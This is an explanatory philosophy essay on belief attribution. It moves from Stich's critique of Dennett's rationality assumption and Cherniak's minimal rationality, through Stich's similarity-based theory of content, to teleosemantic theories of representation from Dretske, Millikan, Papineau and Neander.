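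Stich's other objection is that a way of reasoning can be reliable without being valid. Suppose someone sees that the path is wet and concludes that it has rained, because rain always makes the path wet. The inference is a fallacy, since something else could have wetted the path. In a village where nothing else ever does, she will always be right, but if she moves to a town where the council washes the pavements, she will make mistakes. According to Stich, social psychologists have described many such strategies, which ordinarily work well but which people readily extend too far. So even if selection did guarantee mostly true beliefs, it wouldn't guarantee that creatures reached them rationally.

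Dennett could avoid both objections by defining rational ways of thinking as those that natural selection favours, and Stich thinks some of Dennett's remarks point in this direction. The claim that evolved creatures believe, want and do what they ought to unless they are malfunctioning would then be true by definition, and no observation could count against it. An observer who saw an animal make a strange inference could not say that the animal was working properly but reasoning badly, and would have to say either that selection favoured inferences of that kind or that the animal was malfunctioning.

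Stich argues that, on this view, logic, decision theory and game theory would no longer help anyone work out what a creature ought to believe, because selection sometimes favours thinking that departs from all of them. To find out what the animal ought to believe about the berries, an observer would need to know about its physiology and environment, how often its ancestors had met poisonous berries, and what else they had to eat. That would defeat the purpose of the intentional stance, which let the observer in Mrs Gardner's kitchen predict the bottle of wine without knowing anything about the caller's evolutionary history. Stich adds that the beliefs assigned by this method would probably not match the ones people ordinarily attribute.

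Defenders of the functional view also appeal to past selection, but they don't have to claim that it made creatures rational.

### The soft line and the rules of chess

The soft line accepts that people fall well short of the ideal and changes the theory to fit them. A theorist would first describe ideally rational systems and then imperfect versions of them, each with specified defects of memory, reasoning and so on. Experiments would show which imperfect version best predicts the behaviour of a particular person or species. The boy at the lemonade stand, for example, might count as rational except for a weakness in arithmetic. A customer could then describe his mistake without giving up the intentional stance.

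Dennett considered a proposal like this in 1971. He supposed that every system *S* has a set *T* of transformations that lead it from some beliefs to others. If *S* were ideally rational, *T* would include every valid inference. An actual system must have a smaller set, but the set can't be empty, or the system wouldn't have beliefs. Dennett asked what could justify choosing some set between these extremes as the right one "for earthlings, for ten-year-old girls". He compared setting a permitted level of error to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves would be a legal game.

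He was more sympathetic ten years later, in "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology". He granted that people use generalisations learned from experience to add to and correct the predictions they deduce from an idealised concept of their neighbours. But he insisted that the framework underlying these generalisations is still normative.

Stich prefers the soft line to the hard line and considers it similar to his own view, on which we measure other people against ourselves. But he objects to the special position the soft line gives to ideal rationality, which plays no part in his account.

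### How rational a believer has to be

Cherniak answers Dennett's question about where to set the standard, and his answer offers a way to test the soft line. He begins with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches the opponent run in and take the photograph from its hiding place. To predict this, Holmes has to assume that the opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and will act accordingly. He doesn't have to assume that the opponent is never careless or forgetful.

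As with Dennett's mouse and the cat, a theory that places no demands on a believer's rationality couldn't support this prediction. Cherniak's example of such a theory is that people believe whatever they would assent to. A theory that demands ideal rationality couldn't support the prediction either, because it doesn't apply to humans like the opponent. Cherniak concludes that people must rely on something between the two. In his account of *minimal rationality*, a believer attempts some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would tend to satisfy her desires if her beliefs were true. She must also avoid enough of the others, since even a creature that behaved at random would sometimes do something sensible. She also makes some of the sound inferences that seem useful to her and removes some of the inconsistencies among her beliefs.

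This argument works only if the ideal is useless for predicting human beings. Economists have defended ideal rationality by comparing it to idealizations like the ideal gas laws, which give engineers good results although no actual gas obeys them exactly. Cherniak thinks human reasoners are much too far from the ideal for the comparison to hold. An ideal reasoner would find most of mathematics trivial, but when Cherniak wrote, nobody knew whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) followed from the accepted axioms of arithmetic. Many people had accepted those axioms and wanted to know the answer all their lives.

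Even avoiding contradictions is difficult. One way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is to write out a truth table, which has a row for every possible combination of truth and falsity. Each additional independent claim doubles the number of rows, so a table for 100 claims would have about 10³⁰. A machine that checked a billion billion rows every second would take about 40,000 years to finish.

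Dennett had asked why the standard should be set at one level short of perfection rather than another. Cherniak finds the reason in the psychology of the particular believer. People who attribute beliefs already have a rough theory of which inferences human beings find easy. They also know that someone may have two beliefs without thinking of them together. Suppose a trumpeter believes that the landlord will be angry if she plays, and also believes that she is playing. If she has both thoughts in mind, it would be very odd for her not to conclude that the landlord will be angry. If she hasn't put them together, the same failure is less serious. Cherniak (1983) argues that the structure of human memory matters to philosophy for this sort of reason, and that forgetfulness isn't just a practical problem.

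These considerations distinguish well between Stich's examples. Oscar couldn't have made the inference he needed, so his failure to make it isn't evidence that he didn't believe the data. Otto's story is so hard to believe because his inference was about as easy as inferences get and, by his own account, he had everything he needed in mind. The astronaut who overlooked the asteroid resembles the trumpeter who hasn't put her two beliefs together. How much arithmetic to expect of the boy depends on what boys his age can usually do, which we could find out.

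Cherniak also distinguishes how well someone must reason to have beliefs from how well she ought to reason. On his account, she ought to make all the sound inferences that are feasible for her and would be useful by her own lights, but she can fail to make some of them and still have beliefs. This distinction weakens Dennett's comparison with chess. Players who break the rules without noticing are still playing chess, and the astronaut can likewise have beliefs and reason badly about them, without any need for a rule that permits bad reasoning.

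The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists Cherniak among those who accommodate human limits by changing the standard of rationality. It classes the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on heuristics and biases as an account of people failing to meet the standard. But Cherniak does some of both, since he lowers the standard to what is feasible and still expects people to fall short of it. This is a problem for Dennett's first rule, because people don't believe everything they ought to believe, even when the standard requires only what they can manage.

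Cherniak doesn't say exactly where the minimum lies. A believer has to make enough of the easier inferences, but perhaps no particular inference is required, and he leaves the question open even for modus ponens. Psychology can therefore explain why Otto's lapse is worse than Oscar's without determining how many such lapses it would take before we stopped calling Otto a believer. Cherniak accepts some vagueness. A vague description can still be useful, as when we warn a guest that an antique chair is fragile even though nobody has measured how much weight it will bear.

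His account raises a more serious difficulty for the soft line, which describes an actual believer as an ideal one with certain defects. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, responds to Cherniak by distinguishing idealisations that only simplify quantities, which a theorist can reverse, from those that are irreversible. If people differed from ideal reasoners only in the size of their memories, the soft line could reverse the idealisation by putting in a smaller number. But people also have to choose which inferences to attempt. Someone who believed *p* and spent her time inferring "*p* and *p*", then "*p* and *p* and *p*", would reason validly but never learn anything useful. A system that already believes every consequence of its beliefs doesn't face this choice. Cherniak argues that people can't always make it by reasoning, because they would first have to choose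 which reasoning to do, and so on without end. Some other mechanism must steer them towards useful inferences. A theorist can't describe that mechanism by taking abilities away from an ideal reasoner, and so has to study how people actually think.

### If Martians controlled people's bodies

Stich also objects to Dennett's *instrumentalism*, the view that beliefs are devices for predicting behaviour and needn't correspond to anything inside the believer. Cherniak thinks that ideal standards of rationality encourage this view. If having beliefs requires ideal rationality, then it is never strictly true that a human being believes something, and beliefs can be at most "useful myths". Attributions of belief to human beings can be true if minimal rationality is enough.

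In his 1980 reply, Dennett said that human beings would still count as believers after almost any discovery in psychology or physiology. He conceded an exception for science fiction, such as finding out that some "people" are organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich's own argument starts from this concession. He agrees that we wouldn't regard the puppets as believers or as moral agents, but he doesn't see how Dennett can say so. The puppets' behaviour is as easy to predict from the intentional stance as anyone else's, and on Dennett's account that should be enough, whatever is in their heads. Stich concludes that the notion of belief that matters to morality isn't instrumentalist, though he calls this a hunch and admits he can't offer much argument for it.

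Dennett could reply that anyone who knew about the Martians would predict the puppets' behaviour better by working out what the Martians wanted, so the beliefs and desires belong to the Martians. This explains why the discovery would be disturbing. But it also means that two bodies could behave identically for years and only one of them have beliefs, because the other has a radio receiver in its head. If so, whether a body has beliefs depends partly on what is inside it, not just on how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour.

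### Whether "ought to believe" has a general meaning

For most of the essay Stich assumes, for the sake of argument, that philosophers could develop a general theory of what a system ought to believe. At the end he doubts that they even know what such a theory would be about. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices, which explained planetary motion by whirling matter, whether Richard Nixon ought to have believed that he wouldn't be impeached, and whether the philosopher William James ought to have believed in a personal God. He also asks whether everyone should have a perfect memory and lose a belief only when they acquire evidence against it. The theory would have to cover frogs as well as people, and desires as well as beliefs. Stich wonders whether he or a frog ought to want as many offspring as possible.

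Stich thinks the intuitions Dennett relies on come from several ideas of what a creature ought to believe, and that these often conflict. Descartes's theory of vortices was false, so if he ought to have believed only truths, he ought not to have believed it. If he ought to have believed what his evidence supported, the answer depends on the state of seventeenth-century astronomy and physics, and may be more favourable to him. If he ought to have believed whatever would have helped him survive and reproduce, the theory is hardly relevant.

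Cherniak's work suggests that the position isn't quite as hopeless as Stich claims. On memory, for instance, a person with limited time and capacity has better things to do than keep every belief she has ever formed, just as she has better things to do than draw every valid inference. But Cherniak's "ought" applies to inferences from beliefs that someone already has, which are judged by desires she already has. It can't determine what James ought to have believed about God in the first place, or how many children Stich ought to want.

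Dennett can attribute the theory of vortices to Descartes without deciding whether Descartes ought to have believed it. Descartes wrote the theory down and argued for it, and we can better predict what else he would say if we suppose that he believed it. But then the evidence for the attribution is what Descartes said and did, and an interpreter can weigh that evidence without a general theory of what anyone ought to believe.

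## Stich's alternative of attributing beliefs by similarity to ourselves

We can say that Descartes believed in vortices even if we don't know whether he should have. According to Stich, when we say this we are comparing Descartes's state of mind with one we might be in ourselves.

### What the words after "believes that" do

Stich (1983) gave his fullest account in *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. On this account, the passenger is doing two things when he says that the driver believes the tank is three-quarters full.

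First, he claims that she has a belief, which is an inner state with a certain causal role. Perception and inference produce beliefs, which combine to produce further beliefs and, together with desires, produce action. Stich calls such states "functional" without meaning that they have a purpose. A state with the right causes and effects would be a belief even if nothing had selected or designed it for that role.

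Second, the passenger indicates which belief the driver has by doing a bit of acting. He speaks the words "the tank is three-quarters full" without asserting them, much as someone might say "the boy went like *that*" and pull a face. Stich borrowed this idea from Davidson, who thought that the "that" in "Galileo said that the earth moves" refers to the words after it. The passenger claims that the driver's state is similar to the one that would produce his own words if he were saying them sincerely.

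The "if" matters because people can attribute beliefs that nobody has ever expressed. Probably no one has sincerely asserted that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, but we know what it would mean to believe it. Stich also couldn't define the belief that *p* as the cause of sincere assertions of *p*, because a sincere assertion of *p* seems to be just one caused by that belief. He instead assumes that most assertions come about in a similar way, since most are sincere. The belief that *p* is the one that would play the central part if the speaker's words had come about in that typical way.

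The idea goes back to Quine, who said that we report someone's words by imagining ourselves in her state of mind and saying what would then come naturally to us. He called this "an essentially dramatic act", and thought we do the same when we attribute a wish to a mouse.

The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a related *principle of humanity* in 1973. According to MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, an interpreter must assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to reality, and attribute to her the ones the interpreter would expect to have in her circumstances. This makes it easy to attribute errors that the interpreter would also have made, such as the stranger's belief that the sprinkler's water was rain.

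Grandy's principle is a way of finding out what someone believes, whereas Stich explains what we claim when we say that she believes it. The man who bet that rabbits are birds illustrates the difference. Hardly anyone would expect to share his belief, but anyone can say what he believed by acting out the assertion "rabbits are birds".

### How similar the states have to be

Stich looked for a definition of when two beliefs have the same content, but decided that there isn't one. One of his reasons was the case of Mrs T, which he retells in *Replies to Critics*. Mrs T, born in 1880, followed politics closely and was deeply shocked when President McKinley was assassinated in 1901. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. Shortly before her death, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she answered at once that he was assassinated. But she couldn't say whether assassinated people die,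 what death is, or whether she was dead.

Stich based the example on a real patient, but stipulated that she had lost only her memory. He thinks she clearly believed in 1901 that McKinley was assassinated and clearly didn't believe it at the end, but her state became less like ours gradually, so there was no moment when she stopped believing it.

Stich describes three main kinds of similarity between beliefs. *Causal-pattern similarity* is similarity in how they interact with perception, other mental states and behaviour. *Ideological similarity* is similarity in the other beliefs that surround them, which Mrs T lost. *Reference similarity* is similarity in what the words used to express them refer to. For example, when an Englishman says "chicory is bitter", an American may report him as believing that endive is bitter, because the English use "chicory" for what Americans call "endive".

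Which kind of similarity matters most depends on why we are asking. Suppose two quiz show producers want to stop little Alice from winning the grand prize. One suggests asking her what *E* equals in Einstein's equation, and the other objects that she knows that *E* = *mc*². That seems natural to say, but if Alice had to use the equation to solve a problem, we would say that she didn't really believe it. The purpose of the question also matters for Mrs T. Suppose she can stop her husband's electric shocks by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. If she rushes to the red button, it is hard to deny that she does so because she believes he was assassinated.

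Attributing beliefs by similarity may seem to make belief too vague, since changing a single word can make a true report of someone's belief false. Stich replies that judgements of similarity can also be very exact. For example, an expert comparing a Rembrandt with a forgery under a microscope wouldn't call them very similar if the forger had left out the sitter's earrings.

Stich's evidence for these claims was what he and a handful of colleagues and graduate students found natural to say. He later doubted that philosophers' intuitions are a good guide to other people's. Hewson, a cognitive scientist, gives empirical evidence that people's ordinary concept of belief is narrower than Stich claimed and depends on a state's causal role inside the head. If she is right, reference matters less than he thought, though causal-pattern similarity could still matter just as much.

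### Familiar and exotic mistakes

The similarity view explains why people readily describe some failures of reasoning and are baffled by others. We hesitate to say that someone believes that *p* when the inferences surrounding her state are very different from those surrounding our own belief that *p*. Since we think of ourselves as fairly rational, gross irrationality makes beliefs hard to attribute, as Dennett noticed. But we also know that we forget things and get sums wrong, so the boy at the lemonade stand can believe what we believe about quarters and still give the wrong change. We can also imagine failing to see what our data entailed, as Oscar did, but we can't imagine failing to act on the red light, as Otto did.

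Stich calls this standard "Protagorean parochialism", after the Greek philosopher Protagoras, who said that man is the measure of all things. Cherniak asks which inferences are easy for the believer, while Stich asks whether the believer's inferences resemble those of the person describing her. The two accounts usually agree when people describe one another, but they may not when a person describes a dog.

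### What a dog believes about a bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, imagines a dog called Fido who watches his master bury a bone in the yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. We naturally explain this by what Fido wants and believes, just as we explain what people do. Stich thinks it would be remarkable if such explanations worked for people but not for higher animals, given how closely the two are related.

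It is hard to say exactly what Fido believes. He knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear. He can't tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in meat-flavoured soya, and nobody could explain the difference to him. If a person were this ignorant about bones and couldn't be taught, we wouldn't say he had beliefs about them.

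The philosopher David Armstrong thought that generations of research on dogs might reveal the exact content of their beliefs. Stich argues that even if this research were complete, and psychologists had a full list of the shapes, textures and organic molecules that make a dog, Fido, respond to something as a bone, they still couldn't say what Fido believes. He doesn't believe that an object with those molecules is in front of him, because he knows no chemistry. We could describe his belief in our words only if he had a network of related beliefs much like our own, and he doesn't.

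Davidson also thought that attributing a belief requires many others in the background, but he required them to be mostly true, whereas Stich requires them to be mostly shared with us. If a creature had no false beliefs but lacked most of ours, it would meet Davidson's requirement, but we would still struggle to say what it believes.

Stich concludes that Fido may have states that work like beliefs but whose content we can't express. If we call them beliefs, we have no obvious way to say when they are true, and it is hard to call Fido's inferences rational, since good inferences generally lead from truths to truths. If we refuse to call them beliefs, then whether a state is a belief depends on how much its owner resembles us, which is a poor basis for a science of behaviour. Stich thinks the ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle the matter and, paraphrasing his young son, says that animals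 "a little bit" do have beliefs and "a little bit" don't.

In practice we are often less strict than this. Stich later observed that in everyday life we sometimes attribute beliefs with the same content to Einstein, a brain-damaged person and a dog. That fits his 1983 account, since "he thinks there's a bone there" may be good enough for someone who only wants to know where Fido will dig.

### The risk that there are no beliefs

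On the similarity view, puppets that Martians control by radio have no beliefs, because a receiver plays the causal role that beliefs play in us.

Dennett used an example to argue against identifying beliefs with inner states. Jacques shoots Pierre dead in Trafalgar Square, and Sherlock arrests Jacques on the spot. Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but their experiences and interests are so different that they can hardly all be in the same functional state. Stich agrees that they probably aren't, but replies that their states only have to be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation.

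But if beliefs are inner causes, there might not be any. Stich accepts that if the brain isn't organised the way common sense assumes, nobody has beliefs or desires. Dennett had designed his account to avoid this risk.

By 1988 Stich thought the risk had grown. Fodor had argued that we predict one another well by attributing beliefs and desires, and that the only serious explanation was that the brain really contains such states, perhaps as sentence-like representations that it manipulates by rules. Stich said there had been no good answer to this argument until researchers began to build *connectionist* models, networks of simple connected units that simulated some of the same behaviour without sentence-like representations. Like brains, and unlike the older models, these networks also tended to degrade gradually when damaged. Fodor's explanation was therefore no longer the only one, though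 Stich thought it too early to know whether connectionism would succeed.

Stich saw three possible outcomes. Connectionist models might prove worse than the older ones, or they might explain how brains implement beliefs and desires. In either case beliefs would be real inner states. But if the best theory was connectionist and had no place for anything like beliefs, he thought we would have to admit that there were none. Our success in predicting behavior by attributing beliefs wouldn't show that beliefs exist, because discredited theories often predict quite well.

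Stich developed the argument with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon. As Egan explains in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, they claimed that common sense takes beliefs to be separate states, each with its own content and causal role.

Stich had argued that since common sense is badly wrong about beliefs, beliefs don't exist. He later agreed with the philosopher William Lycan, in *Replies to Critics*, that this conclusion doesn't follow. People were once badly wrong about the stars, for example, but the stars still existed. To draw the conclusion, we would need to know how wrong a theory can be before its words stop referring to anything, and Stich doubts that we can learn this from any theory of reference.

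### The child and the analytic/synthetic distinction

Fodor and Lepore object that the similarity view can't handle beliefs that the speaker is unable to express. They imagine a three-year-old who hears his father, Smith, talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by meaning alone from those whose truth also depends on the world. The child thinks that Smith must have some beliefs about this that the child doesn't understand and couldn't put into words.

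The child is surely right. But suppose that "Smith believes that *p*" means that Smith is in the state that would normally cause *me* to say that *p*. Then this thought contradicts itself, because it implies both that there is something the child would say in that state and that there isn't.

Fodor and Lepore raise the same problem about Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet where the stuff people call "water" is XYZ, a substance other than H₂O. On the usual account, someone who has never had any contact with XYZ can't have the belief that her double there expresses with the words "water is wet". On the similarity view, it seems, she can't even think that the double is expressing some belief or other. They find it absurd that what one person can believe should depend on what another can say.

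Stich's work provides the basis for a good reply. His analysis applies to reports that use a sentence to give a belief's content, but we can pick out a belief in other ways. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* he mentions that his students sometimes talk about "Stich's favorite belief". The child can likewise think about the belief behind his father's strange words. Whether Smith has such a belief depends on the causal organisation of Smith's mind, and his son's vocabulary affects only whether the son can describe it.

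Fodor and Lepore could answer that the child also thinks his father believes something in particular, which could be true or false. Stich can reply by using the "if" in his analysis. In *A Content Theory of Belief* he considers future scientists whose theory we couldn't understand, and finds it natural to report their beliefs in their own words. He suggests that in doing so we imagine having learned their theory and come to believe it. The child can similarly suppose that there is something he would say if he knew what his father knows. Someone thinking about her double on Twin Earth could imagine having grown up there.

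I think this answers the objection about the child, who may well grow up to understand the distinction. It works less well for a creature that no human could come to resemble. If we have to imagine giving up most of our beliefs and ways of reasoning, we may no longer be comparing the creature with ourselves.

Fodor and Lepore also reject Dennett's suggestion that the similarity view makes belief a matter of interpretation. It may be a plain fact that John is in the state that would normally make Smith say that it is raining, even though the fact involves Smith. This is a good point against Dennett, but Stich already thought that beliefs were real inner states. He objected that attributions of content are too vague and too dependent on the observer to be useful in science.

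### Systems that reason unlike us

Stich allowed in 1979 that an organism or an automaton might have perception, inference, desire and action arranged much like ours, but a store of beliefs organised in a completely different way. On his view, there might be no sentence in any human language that expresses what such a system believes. As with Fido, finding out more about its workings wouldn't necessarily help. An observer who reasoned more like the system might be able to describe its beliefs even though we can't.

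Saying the right words would also be weak evidence of having the corresponding belief. Mrs T gave the correct answer about McKinley, but we doubt that she believed it, because there was so much else she could no longer say or infer. We would have the same doubt about a language model that produced a true sentence but drew none of the usual conclusions from it.

How much such differences matter would still depend on why we are attributing the belief. The philosopher John Haugeland argued that computer programs of the time didn't really understand the texts they answered questions about, because the programs had no concern for who they were. Stich found this tempting, but pointed out that Haugeland had chosen contexts involving embarrassment, guilt and threats to self-image, where the difference between a computer and a person matters especially. If we only wanted to know whether a program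 had registered who did what in a story, the same difference might hardly matter.

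## The view that content comes from the functions of mechanisms

On the similarity view, what Fido believes about the bone depends partly on who is describing him. Philosophers who hold the functional view think his state has its own content, whether or not anyone can put it into words. They think this content comes from the functions of the mechanisms in his head, and that the history of dogs, and of Fido himself, determines those functions.

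Philosophers call such theories *teleosemantic*, after the Greek word for purpose. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau both published versions in 1984. Dennett appealed to natural selection too, but mainly as a reason to expect evolved creatures to be rational. Millikan disagrees with him in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, where she takes what he calls the design stance to be more basic than what he calls the intentional stance. She thinks that someone who attributes a belief is making a best guess about the effects of certain kinds of natural design. If she is right, an attribution that predicts behaviour well can still be wrong.

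### Why a state can't mean whatever causes it

If Joan's cat-belief means whatever causes it, she makes no mistake when a fox causes it. One repair is to count only causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight and a short distance. But a theorist then has to say which conditions are good without defining them as the ones in which Joan gets it right.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with information, which he called *indication*. On his definition, a fuel gauge's needle indicates that the tank is a quarter full if the tank is a quarter full and the probability of this, given the needle's position and certain background conditions, is 1. So nothing can indicate something false. If the float jams high in a nearly empty tank, the needle stops indicating how full the tank is, rather than falsely indicating that it is full.

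Many philosophers now use a weaker definition, on which one thing carries information about another if it makes the other more or less probable (Rubner 2022, *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind*). Smoke carries information about fire in this sense, even though there is sometimes smoke without fire. But smoke also makes it more probable that a fire engine is on its way. A state can likewise carry information about several things, and the definition doesn't tell us which of them the state is about.

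In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. Things don't always do what they are for, so a state can have the function of indicating a cat even when there is no cat. The proposal needs an account of where functions come from.

### What a heart is for

The fuel gauge has its function because engineers wanted it to show the level of the fuel. Beliefs and desires can't get their content in that way, since wanting something is one of the states that the theory is meant to explain. Teleosemantic theories therefore rely on functions that arise without anyone's intentions. The usual example is the heart, whose function we can work out in four steps:

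1. A heart has many effects. It moves blood around the body, makes a thumping noise and adds to the animal's weight.
2. Some of these effects helped the animal's ancestors. Those whose hearts pumped well tended to live longer and leave more offspring than those whose hearts pumped badly.
3. The offspring inherited genes for building hearts that pump. Pumping blood therefore helps to explain why there are hearts today, and thumping doesn't.
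4. Pumping blood is the function of hearts, including any particular heart that can't do it.

Karen Neander gave a more exact version in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. She defined an organ's function as whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes for the organ. Inclusive fitness is, roughly, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives.

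Philosophers call this a *selected function*. It differs from a useful accident, as Rubner's examples show. An odd thump from the heart may help a doctor diagnose heart disease, and a corkscrew may hold a door open, but that is not what hearts or corkscrews are for. A selected function also need not be what usually happens, since hardly any sperm fertilise an egg even though that is what sperm are for.

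The fourth step allows for malfunction. A damaged heart, like the damaged pineal gland, keeps its function because earlier hearts pumped. If its function were only what it can do now, a heart that could not pump would not be malfunctioning.

Most defenders of selected functions count only fairly recent selection, so penguins' flippers aren't for flying, even though their ancestors used their forelimbs to fly. Selection needn't take many generations. Dretske and Papineau allow functions to come from learning, as when an animal repeats an action because it has brought food before, and others add selection among cultural practices or among connections in a growing brain. Whether training can give an AI system functions in the same way is a further question. On most of these theories, an exact copy of a person that formed by chance would begin with no beliefs, because it would have no history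 of selection or learning and so no selected functions.

### A bacterium and a bar magnet

Dretske tested his theory on marine bacteria that need water with little oxygen. They contain *magnetosomes*, tiny magnetic crystals that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. The field lines slope, so a bacterium that swims along them heads down towards the mud, as Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains. In the northern hemisphere this means swimming towards magnetic north.

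Suppose someone holds a bar magnet near the water and draws the bacteria up to the surface, where the oxygen kills them. Dretske saw that whether this is a natural case of misrepresentation, one that doesn't depend on human convention, depends on how he described the function of the magnetosomes. If their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they misrepresent the location of that water. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they do so accurately, and the bacteria die without any error. Selection seems to fit both descriptions, because the magnetosomes indicated oxygen-free water *by* indicating the direction of the field.

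A second detector wouldn't help. If the bacterium could also find the mud by sensing fading light, its state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or less light". The same problem arises for people. When a woman sees a chair across the room, her state must be about the chair, not the light coming from it, or she wouldn't walk over to sit down.

Dretske's solution was to require learning. A dog can learn that dinner follows the rattle of a tin, then that it follows the opening of a cupboard or the sound of a car. If the dog could learn to use any number of signs, its state can't be about a fixed list of them, which leaves dinner as the only candidate. But requiring learning seems to imply that innate perceptual systems can't misrepresent anything, and by 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued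 that Dretske's later theory also failed to combine correlation with function, though he thought its failures suggested how to develop a better one.

### What the user of a state needs

Millikan gives more weight to how a creature uses its states. On her theory, every representation passes from a *producer* to a *consumer*, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are consumers. For a belief, the producer and consumer are parts of the same animal.

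Millikan works out what the splash means by looking at the past occasions on which diving helped beavers to survive, and asking what the splash had to correspond to for the dive to help. It had to correspond to danger at that place and time. Millikan calls this a *Normal* condition because it is part of the explanation of how consumers succeeded on the occasions that led selection to preserve them. A Normal condition doesn't have to be the usual one, so the splash can still mean danger even if nine splashes in ten are false alarms. Beavers dive today only because diving helped their ancestors when the danger was real.

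The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* apply the theory to Dretske's bacterium. The magnetosomes are useful because they move the bacterium away from oxygen. In Millikan's terms, they are the producer, and the machinery that drives the bacterium forward is the consumer. That machinery helped ancestral bacteria by taking them to water with less oxygen, which it could do in the usual way only if they were pointing towards such water. So the alignment means something like "less oxygen this way".

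The earth's magnetic field explains how the bacterium came to point the right way, but it isn't part of the content, because Millikan's theory uses the least detailed explanation of how the consumer succeeded. Kingsbury (2006), in *A proper understanding of Millikan*, illustrates this with the heart, where the explanation of how it pumps has to mention the electrical impulses that stimulate it, but not where they come from. Similarly, the explanation of how swimming saved the bacterium has to mention that it was pointing away from oxygen, but not what turned it that way. The bacterium's state is therefore false when the bar magnet turns it towards the surface.

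Hussain, writing for a Harvard science site, explains that real magnetic bacteria also respond to oxygen, and swim backwards if there is too little of it. "Less oxygen this way" is therefore too simple, and a better answer might mention the oxygen level that suits them. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) reports the discovery of south-seeking bacteria in the northern hemisphere. On Millikan's theory, we would have to find out how swimming that way had helped their ancestors before we could say what their alignment means. This is reasonable for a theory on which content depends on biological history.

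The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that bacteria don't represent anything. He thinks a theory should attribute representations only where they help give a distinctively psychological explanation, and that we can explain a bacterium's movements without them. Some teleosemantic theorists reply that the attribution is useful even here. Others accept Burge's point and add a requirement. Peter Schulte, for example, suggests that the producer must be able to keep track of something, such as an object's size, while the stimulation it receives changes. The bacterium would then have a function without a representation, but could still serve as a simple model of how functions fix content.

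### From satisfied desires to true beliefs

Papineau's theory starts with desires. A desire's function is to produce the effect that led selection or learning to favour the ability to form such desires, and that effect is its content. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who wants to get food goes to look in the fridge. Doing so will satisfy her desire if there is food in the fridge, so the content of her belief is that there is food in the fridge.

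No action depends on only one belief. Someone who goes to the fridge, for example, must have beliefs about where it is and whether she can walk to it. Papineau replies that we should apply his rule to sets of beliefs and find the content of each belief by comparing the sets it belongs to. A harder problem is that true beliefs don't guarantee success. Kingsbury points out that someone tied to a railway track may have only true beliefs about her situation and still be unable to satisfy her desire to survive. Actions based on false beliefs can also succeed by luck. A man who wrongly thinks it will rain may take an umbrella and then need it when a water pipe bursts.

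Millikan's theory avoids both problems because a Normal condition only has to explain the successes that mattered to selection. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The umbrella kept its owner dry, but not in the way that explains why people have beliefs about the weather.

In *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau comes closer to Millikan's view. His example is monkeys' alarm calls. The behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines the call's content, which is the circumstance in which that behaviour would be appropriate. This extends his account to creatures that may have no desires.

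Fodor suspected that such theories were circular. If Millikan says that the desire to be rich has the function of making someone rich, she may have "sneaked a look" at the desire's content. Kingsbury agrees that this is how people usually identify the function, but denies that it makes the theory circular. The desire has its function because of what happened in the past, however we find out about it. Biologists also guess at an organ's function from what it does now, because they rarely have a record of how it evolved. This answers the charge of circularity, but in practice the functional theorist often has to start from the same everyday attributions as everyone else.

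### What a frog's eye responds to

A frog darts its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. On Millikan's theory, the state that triggers the tongue means that there is food in front of the frog, because tongue-darting helped ancestral frogs only when it brought them food.

Neander instead bases content on what the producer has the function of responding to. Something can respond only to what affects it, and whether an insect is nutritious doesn't affect the frog's eye. Natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. It favoured a visual system that enters a certain state when something small, dark and moving appears, so the state represents something small, dark and moving. On this theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't misrepresented it. But a frog with a damaged thalamus (part of the brain) may try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own leg,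 and Neander's theory also counts that as an error.

Neander's answer to Dretske's problem about the chair and the light is that selection favoured the visual system's response to the light because it was a way of responding to the chair, and not the other way round. But this doesn't imply that the magnetosomes misrepresent anything near a bar magnet. Oxygen has no effect on them, so if they represent anything on Neander's theory, it is presumably the direction of the magnetic field, which they represent correctly.

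Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary animals called kimu sharpens the disagreement. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise or red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Neander can say that the state means red, but on Millikan's theory it means that there are no snorf this way, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

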